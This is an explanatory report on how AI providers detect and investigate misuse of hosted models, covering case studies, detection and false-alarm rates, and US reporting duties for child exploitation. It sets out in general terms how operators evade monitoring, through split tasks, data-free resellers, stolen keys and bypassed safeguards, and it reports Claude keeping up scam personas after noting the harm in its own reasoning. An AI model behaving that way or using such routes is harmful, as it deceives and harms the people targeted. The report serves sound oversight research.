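In one early case, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to write spam meant to manipulate search rankings. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were clearly working together. To ban them, someone has to trace the description of a group back to the accounts in it, so the privacy protection can't be complete for people Anthropic investigates.

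Anthropic also uses a related method called hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. It used both methods, along with classifiers, in the investigations it published in April 2025. The most unusual one concerned a business that sold political influence and ran more than 100 fake social media accounts, each with its own personality. The business had Claude decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. Each decision looks trivial by itself, so the scheme becomes obvious only when someone sees many of them together.

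Clio is much better suited to catching spammers than someone planning a poisoning. One person's single question about a poison doesn't form a group, and if Clio puts it in a large group about toxicology, it will be hard to tell apart from questions asked by students and novelists.

### Blocking a request and investigating it later

To block a request, a provider needs the text of the request, preferably with the conversation so far, and a classifier that works almost instantly. It doesn't need to store anything afterwards or know who the user is. Anthropic's classifiers can examine a prompt when it arrives and check Claude's reply before or after the user receives it. On its most capable models, Anthropic now automatically blocks certain requests, such as for help developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things, so Anthropic runs a verification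 programme that lets security professionals continue with some of the riskier work.

Blocking is difficult when a request is harmless on its own. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes malware called HONESTCUE, which sends Gemini a fixed prompt asking for code and then runs that code on the victim's machine to download more malware. Google judged that the prompt was unlikely to seem malicious to anyone who didn't know where it came from.

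An investigation requires stored records, a way to connect them to an account, and people with time to read them. The retention periods described earlier determine how far back investigators can look. Anthropic can keep a flagged chat far longer than one a user has deleted, so even a flag that nobody acts on at the time can preserve text that a later investigator may need.

Stored activity can help a provider investigate misuse after its model refuses a request, as one of OpenAI's cases shows. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI then found social media posts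 that matched the report, including an unusual hashtag.

The refusal had not prevented the campaign, and a system that only blocked requests would have missed the connection between the two conversations. They were about two weeks apart, so 30 days of records would have been enough to link them. The user's other status reports described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff and Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, that the operators ran themselves. OpenAI learned about the work on other models only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the reports.

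### Where the leads come from

Several of the cases that AI companies have published began with a tip from another company. OpenAI started investigating a Russian-linked operation that placed articles in African news outlets after a lead from Meta. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp, which Meta owns, and led OpenAI to ban a network of accounts in Cambodia. The scammers met their victims on WhatsApp and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to them, so each company could observe a different part of the scam.

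OpenAI rarely discloses what first drew its attention to an account. Disclosing this could help others avoid detection, but the omission makes it hard to judge how many cases the automated systems would have found on their own.

Evidence from outside its own service also helps a provider judge what happened after a user left the chat. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), investigators matched text and images from ChatGPT to posts on X about data centres and electricity prices. The posts got little or no attention. For scams, OpenAI often has little evidence except the scammers' own messages. In the Cambodian case, the messages suggested that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses.

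Google can see more misuse than most providers because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for other organisations. Google's reports combine evidence from those investigations, from Gemini and from its own research. In one case, hackers used Gemini to look for sensitive account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the same hackers target all of those accounts with deceptive messages.

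Google has also found probable AI misuse without a record of the prompts. In May 2026 it reported that criminals had a program that exploited a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The code had unusually thorough explanatory notes, an invented severity score and a tidy textbook style typical of a language model. Google Threat Intelligence Group was highly confident that the criminals had used AI to find and exploit the flaw, but did not believe the model was Gemini. This method could work equally well on code from a locally run model, though it reveals little about who wrote the prompts.

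These published cases are not a representative sample of misuse. Anthropic, for instance, chose the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) because they were notable or novel.

### Who can see the prompt?

The developer of a model is not always the company that receives the prompts. Its view depends on how the user reaches the model.

| Route to the model | Who receives the prompt | What the developer can usually see |
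|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | The developer | The conversation, the account and its past activity |
| The developer's API | The developer | The prompts and the paying customer, with less history under zero data retention |
| A cloud company that resells the model | The cloud company | Whatever its contract with the cloud company allows, which may exclude the prompts |
| An outside firm's product built on the API | The outside firm, then the developer | The prompts and the firm's account, but often not the individual user |

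A developer that sells access through both a chat app and an API can sometimes connect misuse across the two. OpenAI found a scam that used a fake dating agency to target young men in Indonesia. The scammers wrote advertisements and messages in ChatGPT and used the API to automate some of the conversations with victims. OpenAI banned both the ChatGPT accounts and the API customer. If the scammers had bought model access for the automated conversations from a cloud company, OpenAI might have seen only their use of ChatGPT.

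Cloud companies often make confidentiality a selling point. Amazon designed Bedrock, its service for reselling AI models, so that the models' developers could not see customers' prompts, though contracts for particular models may differ. When the developer can't see the prompts, the cloud company has to do the monitoring, and the developer may not be able to connect a suspicious Bedrock customer to an account on its own app.

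When an outside firm builds a product on a hosted model, that firm may be the only one that knows who the user is, and it may have no team that looks for misuse. Some of these products are themselves criminal. Xanthorox, a service sold on underground forums, claimed to have an independent model but relied on commercial ones whose safeguards its makers had bypassed. Its customers may have thought they were avoiding the large AI companies while their prompts were going to one of them.

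Malware can also complicate detection. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, sends Gemini a description of what is on the victim's screen and receives instructions on where to tap. The requests come from the victim's phone, under an access key that the attacker supplied and can replace remotely.

Some users deliberately hide their activity through relay services, which can pool many Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT accounts behind one connection point and make individuals harder to follow. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends that providers look for the network traces these services leave. Criminals also use stolen accounts, so a provider may detect misuse correctly but identify the wrong person. One hacker in Anthropic's September 2026 cases used a victim's API key for about three weeks. Average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled during the year, according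 to Google findings summarised by Mitchell (2026) in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*.

### What Anthropic learned from 832 banned accounts

The most detailed public analysis of misuse on a hosted service comes from Guru and colleagues at Anthropic. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated systems and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers left out accounts banned for hacking in that period if there wasn't enough detail about what the user had done.

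For each account, they wrote a summary of the activity and compared it with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods hackers use. They identified 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques. The most common use was preparation. About two-thirds of the users had sought help writing malware, while only 54 had used Claude for lateral movement, or moving from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered.

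The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat posed by the user, the help the model provided and the actual or potential harm. Security analysts often multiply such factors instead, but then a zero for any one of them makes the total zero. Because Anthropic adds the points, a beginner who accidentally creates a dangerous self-spreading program still gets a substantial score. The scores measure how concerned Anthropic should be and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

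The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Users asked more often for help with what to do inside a network, such as finding its user accounts, and somewhat less often for help with deceptive emails to get in. The change is worrying, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. If Anthropic became better at recognising serious attacks during the year, the share of serious cases among its bans would rise even if hackers' behaviour stayed the same.

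Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. The correlation between skill and the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, which means differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in risk. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Whether someone used the chat app, the API or the coding tool Claude Code made no clear difference to the score either.

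What users asked Claude to do mattered more. Those who used it for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Even this was an incomplete guide. A state-sponsored group that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk users. It stood out because it had built a system in which Claude carried out one stage of an attack after another with little human involvement. A provider has to see the sequence of requests as well as their content to recognise such a system, which is harder when it stores nothing.

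The study describes hackers whom Anthropic caught and whose activity left enough detail to analyse. It would probably miss someone who asked two careful questions and then left. The selection may also help explain why 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, since a coding tool that carries out long tasks leaves plenty of detail. Guru and colleagues conclude that more hackers are using AI, but a sample chosen this way can't establish that. It is more useful for comparing the caught users with one another.

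### What search companies look for

Search companies could do some of the same things. Google's privacy policy allows it to analyse content to detect abuse such as spam, malware and illegal material, which is broad enough to include search queries. Google also warns people whose searches suggest that they are looking for child sexual abuse material. But the policy doesn't commit Google to examining ordinary queries for signs that someone is planning a burglary or a poisoning, and we can't tell from it whether Google does so.

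Nothing in the public account of the Kurtz case suggests that Google had noticed the searches for K.M.'s address before the police asked. But even an excellent classifier probably wouldn't have flagged them, because people look up addresses all the time.

A single search query reveals little, but Google could examine everything a signed-in user had searched for over several weeks, so the difference between search and chatbots is partly a matter of choice. Other search companies have given up that option. DuckDuckGo, for example, has a policy of not keeping search histories that it could link to individuals.

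Google's approach to Gemini is more like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It uses classifiers, protections within the model and account bans to counter misuse. Google openly looks for malicious users when people ask Gemini the poison question, but it has made no comparable commitment about the same words typed into its search box.

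## How much misuse do hosted providers miss or wrongly flag?

Nobody outside the AI companies knows what share of misuse they catch, and the companies may not know either. A detection rate is the number of cases a provider found divided by the number that occurred. Threat reports help establish how many cases were found, but not how many occurred, because providers can't report misuse they never noticed.

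Totals of banned accounts don't measure how much misuse providers miss or wrongly flag. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). But that figure includes people who broke its terms of service or used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, so it doesn't separate serious misuse, such as ransomware, from a student doing homework in an unsupported country. One person can also account for many bans. A producer of fake political news in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts.

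### How a provider could measure what it misses

One way to measure how much misuse providers miss is to plant test cases. Testers open accounts, behave as offenders might, and count how many of the accounts the provider notices. They know how many they planted, so they can calculate the share missed, though they have to guess how real offenders behave. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran a simple test of this kind on OpenAI's complaints system. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful content from ChatGPT. The result is the title of CCDH's report, *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test didn't measure automated detection, but a similar method could.

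An outside auditor could instead read a random sample of conversations that the provider's systems did not flag. This would work for common kinds of misuse, such as scams, but would be nearly useless for rare ones. If one user in a million is planning a murder, an auditor who read everything typed by 100,000 users would probably not find one, and would have invaded many people's privacy.

Auditors also need access to the evidence. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic on a different subject and found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. This small error is hard to spot without seeing the responses. Social media companies have often refused outsiders this kind of access. In the vast majority of disputes between users and platforms over suspended accounts in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency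 Report* (2026), the platforms could not or would not provide the content behind the decision.

A third method is to start with people whom police caught in some other way, find their accounts, and check whether the provider had flagged them before the arrest. This would leave out offenders who are never caught, but it would include some whom the provider missed.

Tips from outsiders also reveal some of the misuse that providers miss. Such tips led Anthropic to two of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. Investigators at All Eyes on Wagner alerted it to a Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI alerted it to someone mass-producing political posts in Kenya. Anthropic's own systems had apparently not led it to either. Two in nine isn't a miss rate, though, because Anthropic chose which operations to publish and couldn't include any that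 nobody had noticed.

### A base-rate example

Even a very accurate system produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning serious violence. A classifier flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then examine every flag, keeping 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones.

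| Stage | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share planning violence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Kept by reviewers | 810 | about 10,000 | 7.5% |

The system has narrowed a billion people to about 10,800 and raised the share of real planners 75,000-fold. But more than nine in ten of the remaining people are innocent, and the system has missed 190 planners, 100 because the classifier didn't flag them and 90 because a reviewer dismissed the flag.

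If each flag took five minutes, a million of them would take about 50 people a year to review. Each reviewer would see a real planner roughly once every 12 working days and spend the rest of the time on novelists, angry people and fans of crime shows. Someone who has dismissed a thousand flags in a row may well dismiss a real one too, so reviewers would probably keep fewer than the assumed 90% of true flags.

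About a million innocent users would have a stranger read their conversations, and most would never find out. The 10,000 whom reviewers wrongly kept on the final list would lose their accounts if the provider banned everyone on it. If the provider gave the whole list to the police, officers would investigate about 12 innocent people for every planner.

Reducing false alarms would raise the share of real planners on the final list far more than catching more planners would. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.01% of innocent users instead of 0.1%, that share would rise from 7.5% to about 45%. If it caught 99% of planners instead of 90%, the share would rise only to about 8%, although the list would include 81 more planners.

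The base rate matters even more. If the same system looked for scammers, and a million of the billion users were scammers, almost 99% of the people on the final list would be guilty. A provider that is good at finding scammers may therefore still be poor at finding would-be murderers, even with equally accurate tools.

The example understates the risk of false flags by giving each user only one chance of being wrongly flagged, whereas a classifier normally scores each conversation or message. If errors were independent, a false-flag rate of 0.1% per conversation would give someone who had 1,000 innocent conversations a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Errors probably aren't independent, since a crime writer will set off the same classifier repeatedly while most people never do.

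### The error rates that companies publish

Providers publish very little that could replace these invented numbers. OpenAI's European transparency report for 2024 has a section called "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error", but it gives no error rate. The section describes staff training and reports that a new version of OpenAI's moderation model scored 42% better on an internal test. The test measured a combination of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of violations that the model flags). The report doesn't give the starting score, so a reader can't work out the model's precision or recall.

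Neither OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* nor Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) includes an error rate, though the first mentions human oversight to limit mistakes and the second gives an overview of the company's classifiers. Both companies put their detailed moderation figures in separate spreadsheets. Even a detailed count of moderation decisions would leave out the misuse that nobody flagged.

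Appeals provide a little information about wrongful bans. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans. That is 3.3% of the appeals and about 0.1% of the number of bans in the period. The true rate of wrongful bans could be much higher, because many people won't appeal and Anthropic can reject a valid appeal. These figures also don't include users whose conversations a reviewer read before deciding that nothing was wrong.

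In one of Anthropic's September cases, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building tools to spy on people in Iran. This refusal rate covers only one user's most obvious requests, and Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards performed less consistently when the user broke the work into smaller tasks.

### Content that nobody kept

In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would help the chikungunya virus spread and evade the immune system, and to engineer them into live virus. This is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne disease that can cause months of severe joint pain. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they intended to do the work at a military research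 institute.

The combination of subject and institution led Anthropic to investigate the blocked request further. It found that such a request would normally have come through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform used a service with zero data retention, so the content of the scientists' requests wasn't available for later review. The platform's developers had also used Claude through other accounts to help build it, which is probably how Anthropic learned so much about it.

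Anthropic banned the accounts that month, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and told other AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks the operator was developing the platform again under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partners that retained no data. Anthropic later found that the chikungunya research had moved beyond a funding proposal and that Claude had helped edit its outputs.

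The original block therefore worked, but the scientists carried on. Anthropic could trace some of what happened next. If the developers had used only services with zero data retention, Anthropic might have known about just one refused grant application.

### The wrong name on the account

Misuse through a stolen access key appears in the provider's records under the name of the customer who owns the key. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, targeting 42 organisations connected with European politics and gaining access to at least 14 of them. The requests were mixed in with the customers' own traffic, so an investigator who looked only at the account name would have suspected an innocent company.

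Another account, which seemed to belong to a single user, exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic discovered that it belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. A reviewer who assumed the account had one user would have attributed all the customers' activity to the same person.

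Some users don't know which company receives their requests. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers believed they were using Kimi. One of them, whom Anthropic believes was probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of a particular person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic could see this request only because Moonshot had secretly forwarded it, and the account it came through did not belong to the person who asked.

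Both kinds of error affect the detection figures. A provider that bans a reseller's account may count one offender when a dozen people, or none, were misusing it. The provider may also count one person who rotates through 29 accounts as 29 offenders.

### Work in ordinary-looking pieces

A provider can't always recognise misuse from a single request. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. The group used Claude Code in place of human engineers to write and test guidance software. It hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole purpose.

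Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic eventually connected the activity and banned the accounts. By then the group had built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude. There is no evidence that it has put a working weapon into service.

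A request from such a group can look the same as one from a student building a drone, and honest programmers also divide their work into small tasks. Requests for help with paperwork can look just as ordinary. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes, as part of an effort to supply European goods to Russian customers despite export controls. Anthropic says each request seemed mundane by itself.

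In another case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps. These personas talked to at least 25,000 real users over two weeks in April 2026 and produced about 2.36 million messages. In any single conversation, the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled, including a few in which it had identified the harm in its written reasoning.

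A provider has to connect many requests to recognise cases like these, so a better classifier for single messages would help only a little. Someone who splits work across requests and also uses a reseller or zero data retention is therefore much harder to catch than someone who uses only one of these methods. Splitting work between companies similarly makes misuse harder to catch, and one Chinese developer of software for attacking air defences used a self-hosted model alongside Claude.

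### Science with more than one use

Even with complete records, a provider could not always tell whether biological research was misuse, whereas it could eventually recognise the misuse in the cases above. Anthropic describes a researcher who spent several weeks planning experiments on how a dangerous bird flu virus adapts to mammals. The results could help scientists recognise a natural strain that is about to start a pandemic, or help someone create such a strain. Two other researchers studied venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims, and one of them asked Claude to keep its descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports.

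Anthropic's classifier hardly interfered with the venom and toxin work. Anthropic had designed it to keep information about known biological weapons from novices, but these users were experts working on new compounds. The bird flu researcher also got help, but only from older and weaker models, because the classifiers on newer ones blocked such work. News coverage tended to describe these cases as attacks that Anthropic had stopped. A typical headline is *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), on an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

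Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, doubts that the cases show a weapons programme. He told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that the pathogens are current threats to public health and that armies also study diseases to protect their own troops. To judge a project, he would want to know about the researcher's publications, the institution, its funding and other evidence of a weapons programme in that country. Researchers who get around Anthropic's geographic restrictions may be hiding something or may just want the best available tool.

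Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, called the situation "incredibly nuanced", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). This means nobody can say whether the five biology cases were successful detections or false alarms. Any detection rate for this kind of misuse would rest on an uncertain count of detected cases and an unknown total. Anthropic has concluded that a classifier alone can't separate good uses from bad, and it favours restricting the most sensitive capabilities to verified users.

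Anthropic's report comes closest to giving a count in its sweep of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. The sweep found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both good and harm. Gounder points out that Anthropic did not say how many were in the second group.

The sweep is still more informative than a list of striking cases, because it covers a defined period and population and includes the innocent projects. If an outside reviewer classified all 35 and Anthropic revealed which ones its systems had already flagged, readers could calculate a rough detection rate for that population. That rate would leave out anyone whose connection to an institution Anthropic had missed.

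### How long misuse lasts before a ban

A provider that eventually catches everyone may still catch them too late. Anthropic rarely gives both the date when misuse began and the date of the ban, and for the Yemen group it gives neither. The available information is patchy:

| Case | What is known about the timing |
|---|---|
| Chikungunya platform | Anthropic blocked the request and banned the accounts within the same month; the platform's earlier use is undated |
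| Hacktivist using stolen keys | The campaign lasted a month |
| Data thieves linked to the ShinyHunters group | They used one stolen key for about three weeks |
| Bird flu researcher | The conversations lasted several weeks and ran to thousands of messages |
| Russian developers of attack drones | The project began in mid-May 2026, and the ban came by the end of August |
| Editor working for Russian state media | The activity began before Moldova's election in September 2025, and the ban came in December or later |

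The last two rows are inferred from the report's scope, which Anthropic says is activity disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. If both cases fall in that period, the drone developers had at most three and a half months before being disrupted, and the editor had at least two.

Delays of weeks are long compared with the time these tasks take. The orthopoxvirus application took about an hour. In one of the ShinyHunters thefts, the intruders went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Even a reviewer who examined the flag the next morning would have been too late to protect the company. Only automatic blocking can prevent harm from attacks this fast, and a later investigation can at best limit the damage or stop the next attack.

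Long projects give investigators more time. Most of the influence operations that Anthropic found attracted little or no real audience, and the company interrupted several before they could build one. But the published cases probably lasted longer than misuse usually does, because a provider has more chances to notice an operation that runs for months.

A ban doesn't necessarily end the misuse. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. A provider that measured only the time to the first ban would count this as a success, even though the traffic continued.

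### When the provider is the only witness

Anthropic argues that AI companies can see threats that governments and international bodies can't, and its cases give this some support. Investigators have usually learned about secret weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, often after someone has used the weapon. Anthropic saw the Yemen group's guidance software while the group was writing it. The toxin researcher kept details out of official progress reports but revealed them to Claude while drafting those reports.

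Even so, Anthropic saw only part of each project. It acknowledges that its view of the Yemen group's wider programme was limited, and it could not track influence operations once they left Claude. Governments have informants, intercepted messages and satellites, which a chatbot company lacks. It is safer to say that providers see different things from governments, sometimes earlier.

Outsiders can check some of the cases. A surveillance product that Anthropic linked to the company S2T closely resembles one that journalists at Forbidden Stories described in 2023 from a leaked brochure. Microsoft independently reported the method that Russian spies used to attack hotel guests through the wifi. Anyone can compare the posts published by several influence operations with Anthropic's description of them.

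In the biology cases, by contrast, Anthropic withheld the countries, the institutions and many of the scientific details, partly because naming the scientists could expose them to harm. That is a good reason, but it means the public has only Anthropic's summary of conversations that no one besides the company and its users has seen. Koblentz can't look up the scientists' publications without knowing who they are.

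Anthropic also has a stake in how people interpret its evidence. It was planning to go public when the report appeared, according to ABC News. Several of the companies it accuses of copying Claude are competitors. Its argument that safety requires data retention supports a policy that some of its customers dislike. Independent security researchers had already challenged its November 2025 account of a largely automated hacking campaign, as described in *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*.

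The individual cases are still good evidence that such misuse happens, and Anthropic published several facts that embarrass it, including failed safeguards and a platform that returned within days of a ban. The cases are much weaker evidence about how common such misuse is or how much of it Anthropic catches, since the company decides what to look for, what counts as misuse and what to publish. Anthropic gave its chikungunya findings to government authorities, who may be able to compare them with their own intelligence, but the results of any comparison would probably stay secret.

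## When does misuse seen by an AI provider reach the authorities?

A provider that discovers misuse usually decides for itself whether to report it. US law makes an exception for the sexual exploitation of children, which online companies must report once they know about it. No general federal law requires them to report a user who seems to be planning a murder, so that decision depends mostly on the company's policy.

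### The duty to report child sexual exploitation

Companies send their reports to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, has run it since 1998. NCMEC adds its own analysis and makes the reports available to police in the United States and abroad.

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* requires a company to report apparent child sexual abuse material as soon as reasonably possible after gaining "actual knowledge" of it. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to child sex trafficking and enticement (persuading a child into sexual activity). If a company learns only that someone may be planning to make or share abuse material, it may report this but doesn't have to. A company with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million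 after that. A company that files a report must keep the reported material for a year, so police have time to ask for it.

The law does not require companies to search for any of this. Under a privacy clause in the U.S. Code (2022), companies need not monitor their users or what those users write, and Congress has not changed the clause since. Companies must report child exploitation material only once they find it, although Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes OpenAI's investigators as looking for it "as required by law". Lawyers usually explain this limit by pointing to the Fourth Amendment. If the government ordered companies to search, judges might treat them as agents of the police, and the evidence they found could then be inadmissible.

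A company can therefore comply with the law without searching for misuse, as long as it reports what it happens to find. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports, but only about 300 sent any in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total. This concentration is partly due to the size of the largest platforms and probably also to differences in how hard companies look.

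The law also lets companies decide most of what goes in a report. They may include the user's details, a location and the file itself, but none of these is required. Amazon's reports, for example, have contained very little information.

### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

NCMEC received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Of the 2025 reports, 1.1 million came from Amazon AI Services and contained nothing that police could act on, so the 22-fold increase from 2024 does not show that the use of AI to exploit children grew as much.

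Amazon found the material it reported by scanning the data it uses to train its AI models, not by catching a million users. It compared the files with the digital fingerprints of known abuse images. According to Amazon, none of the material was AI-generated.

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* attributes much of the confusion about AI-related reports to a checkbox on the CyberTipline form labelled "Generative AI". Companies can tick it because they found an AI-made abuse image, received a text prompt asking for one, or found an old photograph of abuse in their training data. In the first half of 2025, Amazon ticked the box 380,000 times, accounting for 78% of all AI-related reports. The New York Times took the total as evidence that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. The mistake lasted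 about six months, until Bloomberg reported why Amazon had been ticking the box.

Many of Amazon's reports may not have concerned abuse material. The company had deliberately set its scanner to accept loose matches, which it said "yields a high percentage of false positives". It sent neither the files nor their fingerprints, so NCMEC could not check the reports. The scans may have kept abuse images out of Amazon's models, but they did not show how anyone was using those models.

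NCMEC divides the other AI-related reports from 2025 into six groups:

| What the report concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---:|
| Abuse material that companies found in AI training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file and writing prompts | more than 30,000 |
| Users using AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, without text prompts | more than 145,000 |
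| Other exploitation involving AI, such as through chat | more than 3,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but too little information to say what | more than 133,000 |

These add up to about 330,000, or five times the total for 2024. Even that comparison is uncertain, because the 2024 total may include the 30,759 reports Amazon AI Services filed that year. If it does, other companies' reports rose about ninefold.

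Only the 7,000 or so reports in the second row clearly concern people who had made or possessed AI-generated abuse material. In the largest group, the user wrote no instructions, so the company probably recognised the file rather than the request. For the last group, about 40% of the 330,000 reports, NCMEC can't say how AI was involved.

Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, saw some good news in Bloomberg's findings because they suggested that companies were reporting very little AI-generated material. The full-year figures only partly support this. NCMEC counts 182,000 reports of people who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made abuse material, which is far below 1.5 million but not negligible.

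Companies also often fail to recognise AI-generated images, or at least to label them. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff categorised more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies labelled just over 11,000. A social media company can see that an image shows abuse without knowing whether it is AI-generated, and has little incentive to find out because it must report the image either way. NCMEC's own figure may also be too low, because its staff can mistake realistic AI-generated images for photographs.

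To act on a report, police need to know at least where the offence happened. More than 10% of the reports companies sent in 2025 didn't contain enough information to establish this. NCMEC names 12 companies for which more than half of the reports had this problem, including the AI businesses Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI. OpenAI, which sent tens of thousands of reports, isn't among them. NCMEC noted significant improvements by Amazon and X.AI in early 2026.

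### Why OpenAI's reports increased

The number of child exploitation reports from OpenAI has also risen steeply. The 2024 figures come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, and the later ones from OpenAI.

| Period | Reports to the CyberTipline | Pieces of content reported |
|---|---:|---:|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
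| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

The number of reports grew 79-fold between the first two periods, but the number of pieces of content grew only 23-fold. The average report covered more than three pieces of content in early 2024 and about one a year later. Part of the increase in reports therefore seems to come from a change in how OpenAI divided its findings into reports.

ChatGPT's user base also grew, but only several-fold, so user growth doesn't explain most of the increase. New features probably contributed. OpenAI reports both uploads of abuse material and requests for it, and opportunities for both grow as people use a chatbot more to edit and generate images.

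Better detection would also raise the number of reports. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists a classifier made by Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, among the company's tools. Unlike hash matching, the classifier can recognise new images. Introducing such a tool, or making it more sensitive, could double the number of OpenAI's reports within a month without any change in users' behaviour.

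The figures don't show the number of offenders, either. OpenAI may send several reports about one person, or about one image that appears in several accounts. It also counts supplementary reports, which it sends when it has more information for NCMEC about an especially serious case.

Changes in the law, like changes in detection, can increase reports without a matching increase in misuse. Online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023, when they had no duty to report it, and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year after the duty took effect, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Trafficking is very unlikely to have grown twelvefold in two years. Companies were reporting cases they had previously missed or kept to themselves, and NCMEC considers the new figure more realistic.

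The volume of reports is therefore a poor measure of how much misuse a company detects. A company may report very little because few of its users are offenders or because it isn't looking, and it may report a lot because it is vigilant or because it is submitting false matches. Amazon submitted hundreds of thousands of false matches.

### Threats of violence

If ChatGPT's reviewers conclude that a user is planning to kill someone, US law generally lets OpenAI warn the police but doesn't require it to. The Stored Communications Act restricts what communications companies can disclose about their users, but allows disclosure in emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury. Many American states expect a psychotherapist to act when a patient threatens an identifiable person, but that rule developed for trained professionals who see their patients in person.

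European law is stricter. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content.

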